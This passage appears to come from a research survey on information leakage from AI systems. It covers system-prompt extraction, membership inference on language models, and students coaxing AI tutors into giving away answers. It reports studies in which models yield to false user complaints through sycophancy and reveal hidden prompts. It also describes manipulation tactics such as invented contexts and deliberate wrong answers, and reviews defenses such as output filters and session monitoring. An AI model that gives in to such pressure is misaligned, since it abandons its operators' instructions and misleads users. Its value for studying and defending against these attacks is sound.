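Agarwal and colleagues attribute much of this increase to sycophancy, a model's tendency to give in when a user disagrees with it. In effect, the model accepts the user's false claim that it made a mistake and reveals the text in its correction.

A smaller test measured the effects of the complaint and the repetition separately. The complaint alone, with no earlier request for the hidden text, succeeded 21% of the time. Repeating the request without a complaint succeeded 47% of the time, and doing both succeeded 87% of the time. Asking again therefore accounted for a good part of the increase, and the complaint added about 40 percentage points.

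The starting figure of 17.7% is probably too high. Agarwal and colleagues used an automatic check for leaks and compared it with their own reading of 100 replies from each turn. The check missed no leaks, but only 64% of the replies it flagged in the first turn were real leaks, compared with 96% in the second. A check that misses nothing and raises false alarms must overstate the amount of leakage, though the paper concludes that this one probably understates it. If the sample is typical, the true rise was from about 11% to 83%.

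Agarwal and colleagues also tried seven defenses that needed no access to the model's internals, such as telling the model to treat its prompt as sensitive or rewriting the user's message before the model saw it. With all seven in place, the second message still succeeded 5.3% of the time against closed models, which outsiders can reach only through the developer's service, and about 60% of the time against the three open models in the main comparison. All the models date from early 2024 or earlier, so these figures are a poor guide to current chatbots.

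### Do secrecy instructions work?

In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested four newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast. All four were among their developers' leading models at the start of 2026, though newer ones have since replaced them. The researchers knew the true prompts and measured how closely the extracted text matched them in meaning.

With no defense, the average similarity was 0.719, where 1 is the highest score. A plain instruction not to reveal the prompt lowered the average by 6.0%, to 0.676, though Claude's score rose slightly. A detailed defense that described known kinds of attack and how to respond to them lowered the average to 0.587, which is 18.4% below the score with no defense.

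A defense may also look stronger in a short test than it is. Deep and colleagues put three made-up secrets, such as an access code, in a system prompt and built an automatic attacker that made 10 attempts per round and learned from each reply. After 25 rounds, none of the defenses had failed completely, though most had begun to leak. In longer tests, all five defenses that relied on a model to detect or resist attacks failed, the weakest in round 39 and the strongest in round 277. The leaks usually stayed minor for many rounds and then became severe in a single round.

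Deep and colleagues tested a combination of several defenses that relied on the model. It leaked 23 times in 5,000 attempts, and the worst leak scored too low to have included even one of the three secrets. They conclude that every defense that relied on the model eventually broke, but the combination did better than that suggests.

An output filter that blocked any reply containing pieces of the system prompt was the only defense with no recorded leaks. It was tested in 15,000 attempts, both alone and combined with the other defenses. But the scoring also looked for exact pieces of the prompt, so a reworded secret could have passed the filter without counting as a leak. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems, and the paper recommends the company's tools.

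### Is the extracted prompt real?

Outside a controlled test, the researcher doesn't have the true prompt. A common substitute is to extract it several times and see whether the results agree. Zheng and colleagues did this with 41 commercial and open models and reported success with all of them. To compare two texts, they used a program that turns each into a long list of numbers representing its meaning. If the lists are $a_1, a_2, \ldots$ and $b_1, b_2, \ldots$, the similarity is

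$$\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

The score is 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction. Zheng and colleagues counted an extraction as successful if the average similarity between attempts was at least 0.7.

Agreement between repeated answers is some evidence that they aren't invented, because a model that invents its answers may invent something different each time. But a model can give the same invented answer repeatedly, just as Opus told the same joke for 11 different secrets. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer, and six of those 11 never named the right one, yet all 11 passed the agreement test.

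Other details raise further doubts about the results. Zheng and colleagues classed 68% of the recovered prompts as basic identity and general guidelines about being helpful and harmless, which a model could produce from its training without a hidden prompt. They rated only 2% as word-for-word text. They also reached the models through a service for programmers, where many open models may have had no hidden prompt.

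Zheng and colleagues don't report what two unrelated prompts would score, which readers need to know to judge their threshold of 0.7. In an example that illustrates the method, two descriptions of an assistant that is helpful, honest and unwilling to help with crimes score 0.891. Many chatbots would describe themselves that way, so two different prompts might easily pass.

The missing baseline also makes it hard to judge the defenses. Suppose unrelated prompts typically score 0.5. The drop from 0.719 to 0.587 would then be about 60% of the similarity above that level, rather than the published 18.4%, and the plain instruction would remove about 20% rather than 6.0%. If unrelated prompts scored close to zero, the published percentages would be about right.

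Zheng and colleagues checked some results against known text. Their version of the Grok prompt scored 0.89 against the one that xAI, Grok's developer, had published. In tests with known prompts, agreement between attempts closely tracked similarity to the true text. However, they acknowledge that for the other models the score measures agreement rather than accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues had used agreement more cautiously. They trained a separate model on 16,000 extractions from known prompts to estimate how much of the true prompt each result contained, then tested it on prompts outside its training data. Its high-confidence estimates were right more than 90% of the time for all but one of the models compared. This accuracy justifies more trust than agreement alone, at least for prompts like those in the test.

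Even a comparison with the true prompt can mislead. Li and colleagues give the example of an instruction to open a user's calendar, find upcoming meetings and summarize them. A version that tells the model to *refuse* to do all three scores much higher on several common measures of similarity than a faithful paraphrase does. The reversed version contains 20 of the original 21 words in the same order, or 95%, so it would pass the 90% test that Zhang and colleagues used. A whole prompt is less likely to pass with its meaning reversed, but one missing "not" could still matter.

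### Watching for repeated attempts

A service can look for signs of an attack in the user's messages instead of relying on the model to refuse. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called AdvGuard that does this without seeing the hidden prompt or the model's replies. It first checks each message by itself. As the session goes on, it also links messages with similar meanings and looks for signs that someone keeps rephrasing the same request.

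When Nayan and colleagues mixed attacks with ordinary questions, AdvGuard caught 91% to 100% of the attacks and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the questions. They then placed it between four small open models and two kinds of attack that adapted to the models' replies. The attacks recovered the exact prompt 73% to 95% of the time without a defense and at most 1% of the time with AdvGuard.

The pattern check starts only after about 30 related messages, so it would be too late to stop a two-message attack like Agarwal and colleagues'. Until then, the service depends on the check of single messages, which caught at least 95% of attacks in one group of tests but only 69% in another. AdvGuard looks at each session separately, so its rejections can't reveal what other users asked, but an attacker can spread the messages over several accounts.

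False alarms may be a bigger problem in practice than in the tests, where one message in 10 was an attack. If only one in 1,000 were, a false-alarm rate of 3.4% would flag about 34 honest messages for every attack. Most of the rates were lower, but AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session once it detects a suspicious pattern, so a single false alarm can cut off an honest user.

### Property or public text?

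Many companies build their products on a model that anyone can rent, so the system prompt may be most of what sets a product apart. Li and colleagues call system prompts a key form of intellectual property, and Zhang and colleagues note that people buy and sell prompts in online marketplaces. Someone who has the prompt can largely copy the product and may find it easier to get around its rules.

OWASP, a security nonprofit, includes system prompt leakage in its list of the 10 main risks for applications built on language models. Its entry, *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, says the prompt "should not be considered a secret". OWASP advises developers to keep passwords and similar data out of the prompt and to enforce any important limits with separate software. It adds that attackers can work out many of the rules by using the chatbot and watching how it responds, even if they never see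 the exact wording.

OWASP gives the example of a bank chatbot whose prompt includes a $5,000 daily limit on customer transfers. If the bank's systems enforce the limit, a customer who reads the prompt gains very little. If only the chatbot enforces it, a customer might get around it by getting the model to ignore the rule, whether or not the prompt has leaked.

OWASP published a new edition of the list on August 4, 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The risk is now called "hidden context exposure", and Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* explains that it covers any text the model receives that isn't meant for the user. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists it eighth.

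The two views are compatible, because a company can try to stop competitors from copying its prompt without relying on secrecy for security. Copying may be getting harder, but making a prompt longer is at most a partial defense. Li and colleagues found that an older extraction method recovered less as prompts became longer and more structured, and even less when users could see only the final answer, but they then built a method that did better.

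Some companies make their prompts public. xAI has put Grok's on GitHub, the code-sharing site, and a version of the Claude 3 prompt was already public when Zhang and colleagues tested that model. The prompts for Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI, two programming tools, are in their public source code. Zheng and colleagues could also check part of what they extracted from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, because other people had found its prompts in the software that users install.

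## Can replies show what a model was trained on?

A language model receives its system prompt with every conversation. Its training data affects its replies through the model's parameters, which training adjusts until the model's predictions fit that data. The model therefore tends to make more confident and more accurate predictions about records in its training data than about similar records that were left out. Membership inference uses this difference to find out whether a given record was included.

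An attacker who already has a person's record can still learn something private by finding out that the model was trained on it. For example, if a hospital trains a model only on patients with a certain disease, finding out that a person's record was used reveals that the person has the disease.

### Confidence as a clue

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues introduced the attack against machine learning models in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016). They studied classifiers, which assign each input to one of several classes. One classifier sorted shoppers into 100 groups by what they had bought, and returned a probability for each group. To learn how such replies differ between training records and other records, the researchers built "shadow models" that imitated the target, and they knew what data these were trained on. They used the shadow models' replies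 to train an attack model, which then predicted from the target's reply to a record whether the target had been trained on it.

The attack had a median accuracy of 94% against purchase models built with Google's online service and 74% against those built with Amazon's, compared with 50% for random guessing. Much of the leak came from overfitting, where a model fits its training records much better than other records. A Google model that sorted shoppers into 100 groups classified 99.9% of its training records correctly but only about 66% of new ones, and 93.5% of the records the attack flagged were in the training data. A Google model with just two groups did almost as well on new records as on training records, and only 50.5% of the flagged records were in the training data. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) later made the connection between overfitting and such leaks mathematically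 precise in many settings.

The simplest attack flags every record on which the model makes a small error. However, some records are easy, and a model will predict them well whether or not it trained on them. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, dealt with this by working out what to expect for each record separately. They trained up to 256 shadow models on random halves of a dataset, so that each record was in the training data of half the models. For each record, this gave them one range of typical errors for models that had trained on it and another for models that hadn't. They then compared the target model's error, $\ell$, with both:

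$$\Lambda = \frac{p(\ell \mid \text{record in the training data})}{p(\ell \mid \text{record not in the training data})}$$

If $\Lambda$ is 20, an error of that size is 20 times as likely when the record was in the training data as when it was not. This likelihood-ratio attack is still widely regarded as the best at keeping false alarms very rare, according to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026).

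### Why false alarms matter

Suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of 1,000 patients in a city of 100,000 people. One attack correctly flags half of the patients but also wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. That is 500 patients and 9,900 other people, so a flagged person has only about a 5% chance of being a patient. Another attack flags 5% of the patients but only 0.01% of everyone else. That is 50 patients and about 10 other people, so a flagged person has about an 83% chance of being a patient. The second attack is far more dangerous to the people it flags, even though it misses nearly all the patients.

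Average accuracy doesn't show this difference. Carlini and colleagues compare an attack that is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random about the rest with one that is right about each person 50.05% of the time. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first seriously threatens anyone's privacy. They therefore recommend reporting an attack's true-positive rate (the share of members it finds) at a very low false-positive rate (the share of non-members it wrongly flags).

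Two attacks with similar average accuracy can perform very differently when few false alarms are allowed. On one set of pictures, the simple error test averaged 59.4% accuracy and the likelihood-ratio attack 63.8%. When the researchers allowed only one false alarm per 1,000 non-members, the simple test found almost no members, while the likelihood-ratio attack found 8.4% of them.

### When the model returns only a label

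If confidence gives membership away, an obvious defense is to hide it. Shokri and colleagues tried cutting down the reply in stages and measured the attack's accuracy each time:

| What the model returned | Purchase data | Hospital data |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for all 100 classes | 92% | 83% |
| The three most likely classes, with probabilities | 92% | 83% |
| The most likely class, with its probability | 89% | 82% |
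| The most likely class only | 66% | 73% |

Removing 97 of the 100 probabilities made no difference, but removing all of them helped a lot, at least against an attacker who asked about each record once.

An attacker who knows a record's correct class can still see whether the model gets it right. The simplest rule is to call a record a member whenever the model classifies it correctly. On equal numbers of members and non-members, the accuracy of this rule is

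$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{a_{\text{train}} - a_{\text{test}}}{2}$$

where $a_{\text{train}}$ and $a_{\text{test}}$ are the shares of training records and new records that the model gets right. A model that is right about all its training records and 60% of new ones would give the attacker 70% accuracy.

Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, showed that repeated questions can recover most of what the missing probabilities would have revealed. Their main attack measures how much a picture must be altered before the model changes its label. Training pictures tend to withstand larger changes, so the size of the change can substitute for the model's confidence. On a set of pictures in 100 classes, the rule based on correct labels was 83.5% accurate, their label-only attack 88.0%, and an attack using all the probabilities 88.1%.

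Matching the full-probability attack took about 2,500 queries per picture in one test, which cost about 25 cents at the time. A limit on queries would weaken the attack, but with fewer than 100 queries it still beat the simple rule by four percentage points.

The same study broke a defense called MemGuard, which distorts the probabilities but leaves the label unchanged. On purchase data, MemGuard reduced the accuracy of the full-probability attack from 86.1% to 50%, no better than guessing. A label-only attack remained 87.4% accurate.

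Terse replies therefore slow an attacker down but don't remove the leak. However, these experiments used small, heavily overfitted models and measured average accuracy. *OSLO* (2024) notes that earlier label-only attacks typically need many queries and find few training-set members when false alarms must be rare.

### Near-chance results for language models

Large language models are harder to attack because they train on far more data and usually process most of it only about once. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried five attacks on Pythia, a family of open models with known training data. They reported the AUC, the chance that an attack scores a random training text higher than a random text from outside the training data. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Although the attacks used the probabilities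 of individual words, none reached 0.6 on any type of text except computer code, where the best result was 0.72.

Part of the difficulty is that membership in the training data is hard to define for text. Duan and colleagues found that, on average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in Wikipedia passages outside the training data also appeared in it. When they changed a few words in passages that were in the data, the attacks classified the altered passages as non-members, often more confidently than real non-members. A medical note with one word changed may reveal just as much about the patient, so an attack can miss a text even though the model trained on its contents.

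Earlier studies had reported much better results, but many used flawed tests. In WikiMIA, a popular test set, the members were Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and the non-members were articles from after the start of 2023. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Das and colleagues separated the two groups with a program that looked only at which words each article contained. Without access to a language model, the program found 94.7% of the members with 5% false alarms, far more than the best published attack on that test set. An attack could therefore score well by recognizing newer articles, without detecting anything about training.

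Wang and colleagues built a fairer test using models whose developers had saved copies during training. They compared texts that one saved copy had already been trained on with texts that came later in the same shuffled sequence. Programs without access to the model could no longer tell the two groups apart, and none of six published attacks on Pythia models did significantly better than chance.

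These attacks used relatively little compute, so their failure could mean that the models leaked little or that the attacks were too weak to detect it. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran the likelihood-ratio attack on models with up to about a billion parameters, using 128 reference models for each attack. The attack beat chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions. Training one model on the same data ten times raised the AUC from 0.57 to 0.80.

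### One document or a whole collection

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on a single exposure. The researchers repeated a late stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They kept the same data in the same order, except that they substituted in one document, chosen at random, from each of 7,814 pairs matched by source, length and difficulty. They then used the institute's original model, which hadn't been trained on the inserted documents, for comparison.

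For new documents that the model processed once, comparison with the twin gave an AUC of 0.767. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the attack found only 3.8% of these documents. If one in 500 candidate documents were in the training data, more than 99% of the documents the attack flagged would not be.

Results for different documents varied widely around the average. With a separate threshold for each source, the attack found 52% of posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange but only 5.5% of full scientific papers. In a separate comparison of scientific papers, the share found rose with repetition, from 6% after one exposure to 79% after eight. These figures are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each level.

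Evidence accumulates much faster for a whole collection. Thirteen matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the inserted set. A publisher might therefore be able to show that a model trained on its archive, but not that it trained on any particular article.

Testing whether a model was trained on a document requires comparison documents that are very similar but weren't in the training data. When researchers inserted scientific papers into a model's training data, papers they hadn't inserted also became more predictable, because the model had trained on others like them. This increase was nearly twice as large as the additional increase from inserting a particular paper. Without matched papers, a publisher could mistake training on the same subject for training on its own archive.

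Real attackers also don't have an exact twin. A second official model, trained on the same data in a different order, was nearly as useful, but most companies don't publish their training data. Without any reference model, no attack had an AUC above 0.57.

### Attacks that see only text

Commercial chatbots often return text without probabilities. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, estimated these probabilities by asking a model for the next word of a passage many times and counting how often it gave the original word or one close in meaning. They compared the estimates when the passage was preceded by text known to be in the training data and by text known not to be. They report an AUC of 0.91 for GPT-5-Chat, 0.78 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.66 for Claude 4.5 Haiku.

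These scores are surprisingly high. On one Pythia model, the method scored about 0.85 on WikiMIA using only text. Duan and colleagues' attacks used the probabilities too, but on a closely related model of the same size they stayed below 0.6 for everything except code. The flaw in WikiMIA could explain much of that gap. The commercial models were tested on a newer set, WikiMIA-25, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish full lists of their training data, so outsiders can't check directly which passages the models were trained on.

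The method also calls for caution because it relies on known examples. When Niu and colleagues used correctly labeled examples of computer code instead of Wikipedia text, the AUC on WikiMIA fell from 0.85 to 0.57. A method that detected differences in date or topic might also need examples from the same source.

### Restoring a missing or altered word

The tests most similar to error correction ask a model to restore part of a text. A tester can blank out a word, or replace it with a wrong one, and see whether the model supplies the original. A single success is weak evidence that the model was trained on the text, because it may have worked out the word from context or learned it from a quotation elsewhere.

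Suppose someone blanks out ten words and the model restores six. If a model that trained on the text would restore each word 60% of the time and one that didn't would restore it 20% of the time, the likelihood ratio is

$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.2}\right)^6 \left(\frac{0.4}{0.8}\right)^4 \approx 46$$

provided that each word is independent of the others. This is strong evidence that the text was in the training data. But if a model that had never processed the text could restore half the words from context, the ratio would be only about 1.2. The same six correct words would then mean almost nothing. The tester therefore has to know how well a model would do without the text, which is also the hard part of the likelihood-ratio attack.

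*Mask-based Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) reduces this problem by taking a document and blanking out the words that another language model finds hardest to predict. It tests systems that search a database for relevant documents and give them to a language model to use in its reply. If the document is in the database, the model can copy the missing words from it and should restore most of them. Success is therefore evidence about the contents of the database rather than the training data, although a model that had memorized a public copy of the document could also restore the words.

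Researchers can give a model a multiple-choice test in which it has to pick an original passage from among paraphrases. With four options, a model that guesses is right 25% of the time. The original may also stand out by its style, so a fair test needs similar passages that the model can't have trained on, for comparison.

In *Pop Quiz Attack*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 write four multiple-choice questions about each text, and counted the text as training data if the target model answered at least two correctly. The average AUC across six models was 0.873. The researchers had given each model extra training on the texts to be detected, so the result shows a risk for companies that adapt a model to their own records. It doesn't show that the method would detect a text among the trillions of words in a model's original training data.

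A pass mark of two out of four is also low. If each question has four options, a model that guesses at random will pass about 26% of the time. One of the paper's example questions is about a television series' rating, and the options are 0, 3.1, 6.1 and 8.1. Someone who knew nothing about the series could probably rule out at least one. A model could also have learned the answer from a different text about the same series, so a correct answer doesn't show which document the model learned it from.

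Finding that a text was in the training data doesn't mean that anyone can get the text out, either. Of the 1,000 texts that Hayes and colleagues' attack ranked as the likeliest members, 713 were members, compared with about 500 expected by chance. Yet even the easiest of them to extract would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. (An output filter can reveal training text by a different route, through what it blocks.)

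### Differential privacy

Since hiding parts of the reply doesn't reliably stop membership inference, a stronger defense changes the training itself. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result. Developers usually achieve this by capping each record's influence during training and adding random noise. (Organizers of AI benchmarks can add noise to leaderboard scores for a similar reason.)

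A parameter called epsilon, written $\varepsilon$, sets the limit. Adding or removing one record can change the probability of any possible trained model by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, where $e$ is about 2.718. Whatever an attacker asks the model, the replies can therefore change the odds that the record was included by at most the same factor:

$$\text{odds after} \leq e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{odds before}$$

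Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 1 and the attacker starts out thinking that a patient is as likely as not to be in the data. The odds can rise from 1 to at most 2.718, which corresponds to a probability of 73%. If the attacker starts at 1%, the probability can rise to at most about 2.7%. In the same way, an attack with 1% false alarms can find at most about 2.7% of members. (Common training methods meet a slightly weaker standard, which allows a tiny chance of exceeding the limit.)

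This guarantee covers every record and every attack, including attacks not yet invented, but it can make the model much less accurate. In Choquette-Choo and colleagues' tests on small sets of pictures, a private model could match the accuracy of an ordinary one only if $\varepsilon$ was above 100. At that level the odds could change by a factor of more than $10^{43}$, so the guarantee was almost meaningless. The loss of accuracy was much smaller when developers started with a model trained on non-private data and used differential privacy only for the sensitive records.

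Ordinary methods of reducing overfitting are less demanding but don't guarantee protection. Shokri and colleagues found that penalizing large parameters could reduce the attack's accuracy on purchase data from 92% to 77% while raising the model's accuracy from 66% to 72%. On hospital data, a penalty strong enough to reduce the attack's accuracy to 52% also cut the model's accuracy from 55% to 35%.

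The basic guarantee applies to a single record, so it weakens when the same information appears several times. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 and a patient has eight records in the data, the limit for all eight together is $e^8$, or about 3,000. Differential privacy also doesn't hide general patterns. If a model shows that a gene raises the risk of a disease, anyone who knows that a person has the gene can infer a higher risk, whether or not that person's record was in the data. Private training doesn't protect documents in a retrieval database either, because the system reads them when it writes its reply.

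## Do AI tutors give away the answers they hold back?

To find a student's mistake, a tutor must know the correct solution or be able to work it out. The more precisely the tutor describes the mistake, the more of the solution the description reveals. For example, "Check your third step" shows a student where to look, while "Should you be multiplying there?" comes close to telling them what to do instead.

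The answer to an exercise is unusual as protected information because the student is supposed to get it eventually. The tutor withholds it only so that the student learns by working it out.

### Clicking through to the last hint

Tutoring software gave away answers long before language models. Many programs offered a series of increasingly specific hints for each step, and the last hint stated the answer so that a stuck student could continue. Some students clicked straight through to it. Researchers call this "gaming the system", and Muttineni, Narayan and David (2026), in *Leaks by Installments*, trace the abuse of hints back to a 2004 classroom study by Baker, Corbett and colleagues. Two years later, Aleven, McLaren and colleagues published a model of how students seek help, as a step toward software that could teach them to seek it well.

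Kadir (2026), in *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors*, analyzed 942,816 events in the logs of ASSISTments, an online math tutoring program. Last hints, which give the answer, made up about 6% of all events and nearly one in five hints. The logs can't show which of the students who saw them were stuck and which wanted to skip the work. When students soon retried the same problem, they got it right 83% of the time after a last hint and 50% of the time after an ordinary attempt. Students who have just read the answer can easily type it in, so a correct answer after a last hint is poor evidence of learning.

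The older programs could at least identify which problem a student was working on, because people had written the problems and their solution steps in advance. A language model will discuss any problem in any wording. It also writes its hints during the conversation, so nobody has decided beforehand how much each hint should reveal.

### A wrong answer meant to draw a correction

In *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026) tested whether AI tutors can keep an answer from a student determined to get it. They gave each tutor 240 math word problems, 60 from each of four difficulty levels, along with the correct answers. They instructed each tutor to guide the student without ever stating the answer, and warned it that the student would keep trying tricks.

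The researchers then sent the tutors prepared messages based on six tactics. The table shows how often the tutors stated the answer, averaged over six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Three of the models had extra training as tutors.

| Tactic | What the student does | Dialogues with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual manipulation | Invents a situation in which giving the answer seems necessary | 74% |
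| Interpersonal influence | Uses rapport and trust | 67% |
| Request shaping | Reframes the request so that it seems reasonable | 66% |
| Intentional wrong answer | States a wrong answer to draw a correction | 64% |
| Direct request | Demands the answer | 50% |
| Emotional threat | Expresses distress or urgency | 47% |

The deliberate wrong answer uses the same principle as the false remark in the FBI's brochure on elicitation. In one of the study's sample dialogues, a student has to work out how many years it would take to reduce a collection of 3,500 cars to 500 by giving away 50 a year, and insists that the answer is 22. The tutor points out an error in the division, gives the hint that 50 times 60 is 3,000, and then asks the student to find the mistake, although the hint contains the answer, 60.

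The 64% figure covers whole conversations, not single wrong answers. The student could keep sending messages, and tutors that leaked did so after an average of about five to 10 turns, depending on the tactic. The study also had no comparison group of students who made honest mistakes, so it can't show whether a deliberate error gets tutors to reveal more than an honest one, which may look the same to the tutor.

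Giving deliberate wrong answers also adds little for an attacker who has other tactics. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model to play the student, excluding this tactic from its training reduced its success against three tutors by only one to five percentage points.

Simply asking for the answer is a poor test of whether a tutor will give it away. Direct requests to the model Qwen2.5-32B succeeded only 6% of the time, compared with 71% for requests that used invented situations.

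### Reasoning first or checking the reply

For most tutors, the trained student was a stronger opponent than the prepared messages. Zhao and colleagues used this student to test two defenses. In one, the tutor wrote out its reasoning about how to guide the student before replying. In the other, a second program checked each reply for the answer, and a third rewrote any reply that contained it.

| Tutor model | No defense | Reasoning first | Replies checked |
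|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 3% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82% | 38% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 70% | 3% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 80% | 8% | 8% |

Both defenses worked well for three of the models, but the smallest one still leaked in 38% to 61% of dialogues. A larger model wasn't necessarily safer, since the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen leaked more than the 32-billion one. OpenAI's GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced, leaked only 4.6% of the time with no added defense.

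The student had trained only on math, but it did at least as well in other subjects. Against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, it got the answer 88% of the time on both multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. Reasoning first reduced this to 10% for multiple-choice questions but only to 41% for programming. In many of the programming dialogues, the tutor began with guiding questions, moved on to fragments of code that didn't give the solution away on their own, and eventually joined them into a complete program.

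### What counts as giving the answer away?

In the math tests, a reply could count as a leak only if it contained the final number. A program first looked for matching digits, and an AI judge then decided whether the tutor had revealed the answer. The judge agreed well with two people on 30 examples, so the measure seems reliable for what it covers. But it doesn't count hints that leave the student almost nothing to do.

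In another sample dialogue, the problem is to find how many fish someone caught in three rounds. The tutor writes out the three catches as 8 + 20 + 32 and asks for the total. The study counted this tutor as leaking only when it gave the total, 60, in its next reply. GPT-5 once told the student that the answer lay in a narrow range, such as between 9 and 11, where 10 is the only whole number strictly between the two. The researchers noted the hint as a possible partial disclosure but didn't count it as a leak, because the tutor had followed its instructions.

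This also limits what the test of reply-checking can show, because the check, like the scoring, looked only for a stated answer. A rewritten reply could pass both while giving away every step but the last. Zhao and colleagues left the quality of the hints to future work.

Other researchers count even partial disclosures as leaks. *EduFair-Bench* (2026) includes part of the answer, an equivalent form or a key intermediate result, so if the answer is 24, "20 + 4" is a leak. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) uses a five-point scale and gives a middle score to a question so leading that the answer is obvious. In contrast, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sherpa*, block only the final answer when they train a tutor. They argue that judges given broad instructions can miss small disclosures or penalize legitimate help, such as working through one step.

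Near-solutions are more common than full solutions, so counting only full solutions would miss most of the leakage. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) compared help from language models with help from people. The models revealed the full solution 14% of the time, and people did so 5% of the time. Hints that strongly narrowed the problem or nearly solved it made up 45% of the models' help and 30% of people's.

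When the student states the answer, it is harder to tell whether the tutor gave it away. Before training a model to play the student, Zhao and colleagues tried instructing one to trick the tutor, but it often did the exercise instead. With the three general-purpose tutors in the main comparison, this student stated the right answer in 61% to 75% of dialogues, while the tutor leaked it in 4% to 14%. They concluded that the student was following the tutor's hints and solving the problem.

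That could be successful teaching, or the hints could have given away nearly all of the solution. The student may also have sometimes repeated the correct answer from its own instructions, which included it along with an order not to reveal it. With one tutor, the student gave the answer for 78% of the easiest problems and 47% of the hardest, which suggests that it solved at least some of them itself. But a model that can already solve a problem doesn't need a tutor. Showing that the hints taught something would require the student to do better afterwards on a new problem without help.

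### What stricter checks cost

Kadir tested reply-checking with a wider definition of leakage, which includes giving away the decisive calculation or narrowing the search so much that the student no longer works out the key step. Three AI judges rated 599 tutoring replies written by Google's Gemini 3.5, and most of the judges flagged 181 as leaks. A strict check reduced that number to zero, but only by replacing 581 of the 599 replies with standard ones, which the judges found less helpful. About 400 of the replaced replies were ones that most of the judges had not flagged.

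A looser version replaced 505 replies and left 14 leaks. A separate tutor based on the older Gemini 2.5 had only 19 flagged replies without any checking. Its low count may be partly because it had no reference solution to give away. It also wrote its own replies, so the comparison isn't exact.

Checks can also miss leaks that their designers didn't expect. Kadir adjusted a set of rules until it caught every leak in 200 examples. On 200 new examples in which the tutor encoded the answers, the rules caught none. An AI checker caught 83% of the same leaks. In a later test with 480 simulated attacks on new problems, using both kinds of check reduced the number of flagged dialogues from 42 to 8.

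Even a perfect check on each conversation would miss help that a student collects across several conversations. Muttineni and colleagues give the example of a problem about a bus that travels at 54 kilometers per hour for three hours and at 41 for two more, with a fare of 7 cents per kilometer. A student asks for a full solution to the same problem with different numbers, then repeats the steps with the original ones. The tutor's reply contains none of the numbers that a check would look for.

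One defense keeps a record of what each student has learned from the tutor about a problem, even if the student changes the wording or numbers. It blocks any reply that would let the student work out the final answer, or more than half of the steps they haven't yet done themselves. In tests with two small models, asking for the same problem with different numbers revealed the solution 58% of the time with one model and 100% with the other, even when checks covered the whole conversation. With the record, those rates fell to 8% and 18%, and simulated honest students still finished 98% of their problems. For students who asked for one step per session, the record did no better than checking each conversation separately.

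It is debatable whether a renumbered copy is a leak. Textbooks print worked examples so that students can apply the method to new numbers, and a student who can do that has learned something. Kadir's system allows similar worked examples as legitimate help. Recording the copy as a leak makes more sense for a graded assignment, where the student is supposed to find the method alone, than for ordinary practice.

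### What happens to learning?

The best-known evidence that giving away answers harms learning comes from a field experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues reported it in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), and PNAS published the results in 2025.

About 50 classes took part in four 90-minute math sessions in the fall of 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practiced on problems, and then they took an exam on similar problems without help. The researchers assigned each class to one of three groups for the practice period. One group had only books and notes. Another also had a chatbot much like ChatGPT, based on GPT-4. The third had a tutor based on the same model, but with instructions to give hints instead of answers. Its prompt also included the correct solutions and teachers'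 notes on common mistakes.

| | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot, compared with no AI | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Hint-giving tutor, compared with no AI | 127% higher | About the same |

The plain chatbot helped students while they had it but lowered their exam scores by 5.4 points from an average of 32.1 out of 100, or about 0.19 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely students' scores vary, which lets researchers compare results from different tests.) Students with the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the hint-giving tutor wrongly thought they had done better on the exam.

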